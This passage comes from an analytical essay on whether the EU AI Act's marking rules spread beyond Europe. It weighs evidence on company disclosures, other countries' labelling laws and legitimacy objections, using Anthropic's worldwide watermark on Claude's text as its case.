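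Siegmann and Anderljung correctly suspected that much of the Digital Markets Act would not spread beyond the EU, because companies could separate their markets cheaply and would gain from keeping their old practices elsewhere. Less than two years later, Apple changed its practices in the EU but kept its old ones elsewhere.

### Evidence on the AI Act from 2025 and 2026

The largest body of evidence for a wider effect comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed data on 2,973 companies. According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), 47% of the companies that cited the AI Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based". The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* took the analysis as a sign that it was too early to dismiss the effect.

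The 47% is less impressive than it sounds because it is the non-European share of the companies that cite the Act, which depends on how many companies in the sample are European. If, for example, 2,400 of the 2,973 were based outside Europe and 300 companies cited the Act, about 6% of the non-European companies would cite it, compared with about 28% of the European ones. A non-European company may also cite the Act because it sells in Europe and has to obey it there. Showing a de facto effect would require evidence that it also follows the Act where it doesn't have to.

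The same caution applies to the code's signatories. The European Commission lists Japan's NTT, China's Lenovo and Canada's Cohere among those that signed the provider section. The code has therefore attracted companies from outside Europe, but their commitment covers only systems they offer in the EU.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found much less influence. Developers of language models still used the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, but the AI Act had left only "faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the Act, in a supplementary document. The study appeared in November, nine months before Article 50 applied, and a privacy policy is not an obvious place to explain a watermark. If the researchers looked only at privacy policies, Anthropic's help page on marking, which is explicitly about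 the Act, would hardly have changed the result.

There is also little evidence of a de jure effect. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that few countries have imitated the Act. Peru has two AI laws modelled on the European approach, though analysts doubt that it has the means to enforce them. The only other countries the article finds drafting similar frameworks are Canada and Brazil. This is a serious objection to the claim that the Act is becoming the world's model for AI law, but it has little bearing on Anthropic's watermarking, because the company can mark text in countries that have not adopted similar laws.

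Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the Act's procedural and open-ended approach fits experimentalist governance better than Bradford's model, in which the EU exports a finished standard. In experimentalist governance, regulators set broad aims, let others try out ways of meeting them, and revise the rules as they learn.

The rules on text marking support the experimentalist account to some extent. Article 50(2) leaves the technique open, the AI Office will review the code regularly, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose different methods. With Claude, the decision to mark text spread worldwide along with Anthropic's own way of doing it. But experimentalism doesn't explain why Anthropic applied its method outside the EU as well as inside it. Bradford's account of non-divisibility does, so the two theories probably describe different parts of the case.

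### Marking laws outside the EU

If another country's law had required the same watermark, the EU would deserve less of the credit or blame. Three other laws could plausibly have done so.

| Law | Covers text? | Requires an invisible mark? | In force before Claude's watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | Requires a machine-readable mark; for longer chat text, the code specifies a watermark | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
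| California's AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, in images, video and audio | Yes, since August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | Yes, in file metadata; it only encourages watermarks | Yes, since 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | No, a visible label can be enough | Yes, since January 2026 |

California's law is the easiest to confuse with the European one because both took effect in the same week. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggested that Claude's text watermark might "possibly" serve both laws, but Barnes & Thornburg rule this out because California's law doesn't cover text.

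China's measures go further than the EU's in one respect, because they generally require a visible label as well as information in the file's metadata. The provider of a Chinese chatbot can therefore comply without building a statistical pattern into the chatbot's choice of words. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, and Claude's text remained unmarked for a year after the measures took effect, so they are very unlikely to have caused the watermark. They do mean that the EU was not the first to require marks on AI text.

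The timing also makes South Korea's law a less likely reason for the watermark. Anthropic offers Claude there, but introduced the watermark more than seven months after the law took effect. A company can also meet its duty under the law with a visible label, so the law would be an odd reason to build an invisible mark.

The European explanation fits much better. Anthropic's account of its own motives is not conclusive, but the dates and the content of the AI Act both support it.

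### Rules without a vote

The main political objection is that people outside the EU had no say in a rule that now affects their text. Some users who protested in August raised it, and academic critics make a similar point about European regulation in general.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) calls the problem "compliance without legitimacy" and accuses Bradford of turning a description of how rules spread into a claim that Europe has the right to make them. This is not quite fair to her 2014 article, where she states that her purpose is descriptive and leaves open whether strict standards are desirable. By 2021 she was less neutral, and said she expected the EU to be "on the right side of history". The underlying criticism is sound either way, because when a company follows a rule to avoid a fine, its compliance doesn't show that its customers, or even its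 managers, agree with the rule.

For poorer countries, the objection is also that EU rules may be expensive to follow and poorly suited to local conditions. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) warns of "regulatory imperialism". Guatemalan companies that want to sell AI products in Europe would have to meet EU standards, and might then press their own government to impose the same standards at home. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that European rules may not suit the social norms or enforcement capacity of developing countries, most of which had no part in shaping the leading frameworks. These concerns apply more to demanding requirements such as safety assessments than to a watermark that Anthropic builds and pays for. But if a Guatemalan university treated a positive result from a watermark detector as proof of cheating, the student would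 face the consequences, rather than Anthropic or the EU.

Bradford rejects the charge of imperialism, arguing that the EU's influence abroad is largely a by-product of its effort to build a single market. That addresses the EU's motives, but people who object to living under a foreign rule may object even if the EU never intended it to affect them.

The stronger reply is that Anthropic chose the worldwide scope, since OpenAI chose a narrower one under the same law. Euronews overstated this when it promoted its August report on social media with a headline saying EU rules "force" Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide. Still, the EU is partly responsible, because unclear limits and large fines push a cautious company towards marking everything.

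The US government does not appear to have responded publicly to Claude's watermark, although its hostility to European technology rules is well known. The Brussels Times reports that Washington came to see the EU as a hostile regulator that targets American companies. Many Americans regarded the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, as an affront to free speech. Some American companies went to court and others changed only the services they offer in Europe, whereas Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide.

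Bradford thinks foreign governments can do little about the effect, because a company that follows the strictest rule automatically satisfies the laxer ones. That is true only if the laxer rules allow what the EU requires. Suppose Brazil passed a law that gave users the right to switch off invisible marks. A worldwide watermark without an off switch would then be illegal there, and Anthropic would have to treat Brazil differently. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that sufficiently incompatible laws can require separate versions. Although the consultant in São Paulo can't vote in European elections, she can vote for Brazilian legislators who could pass such a law.
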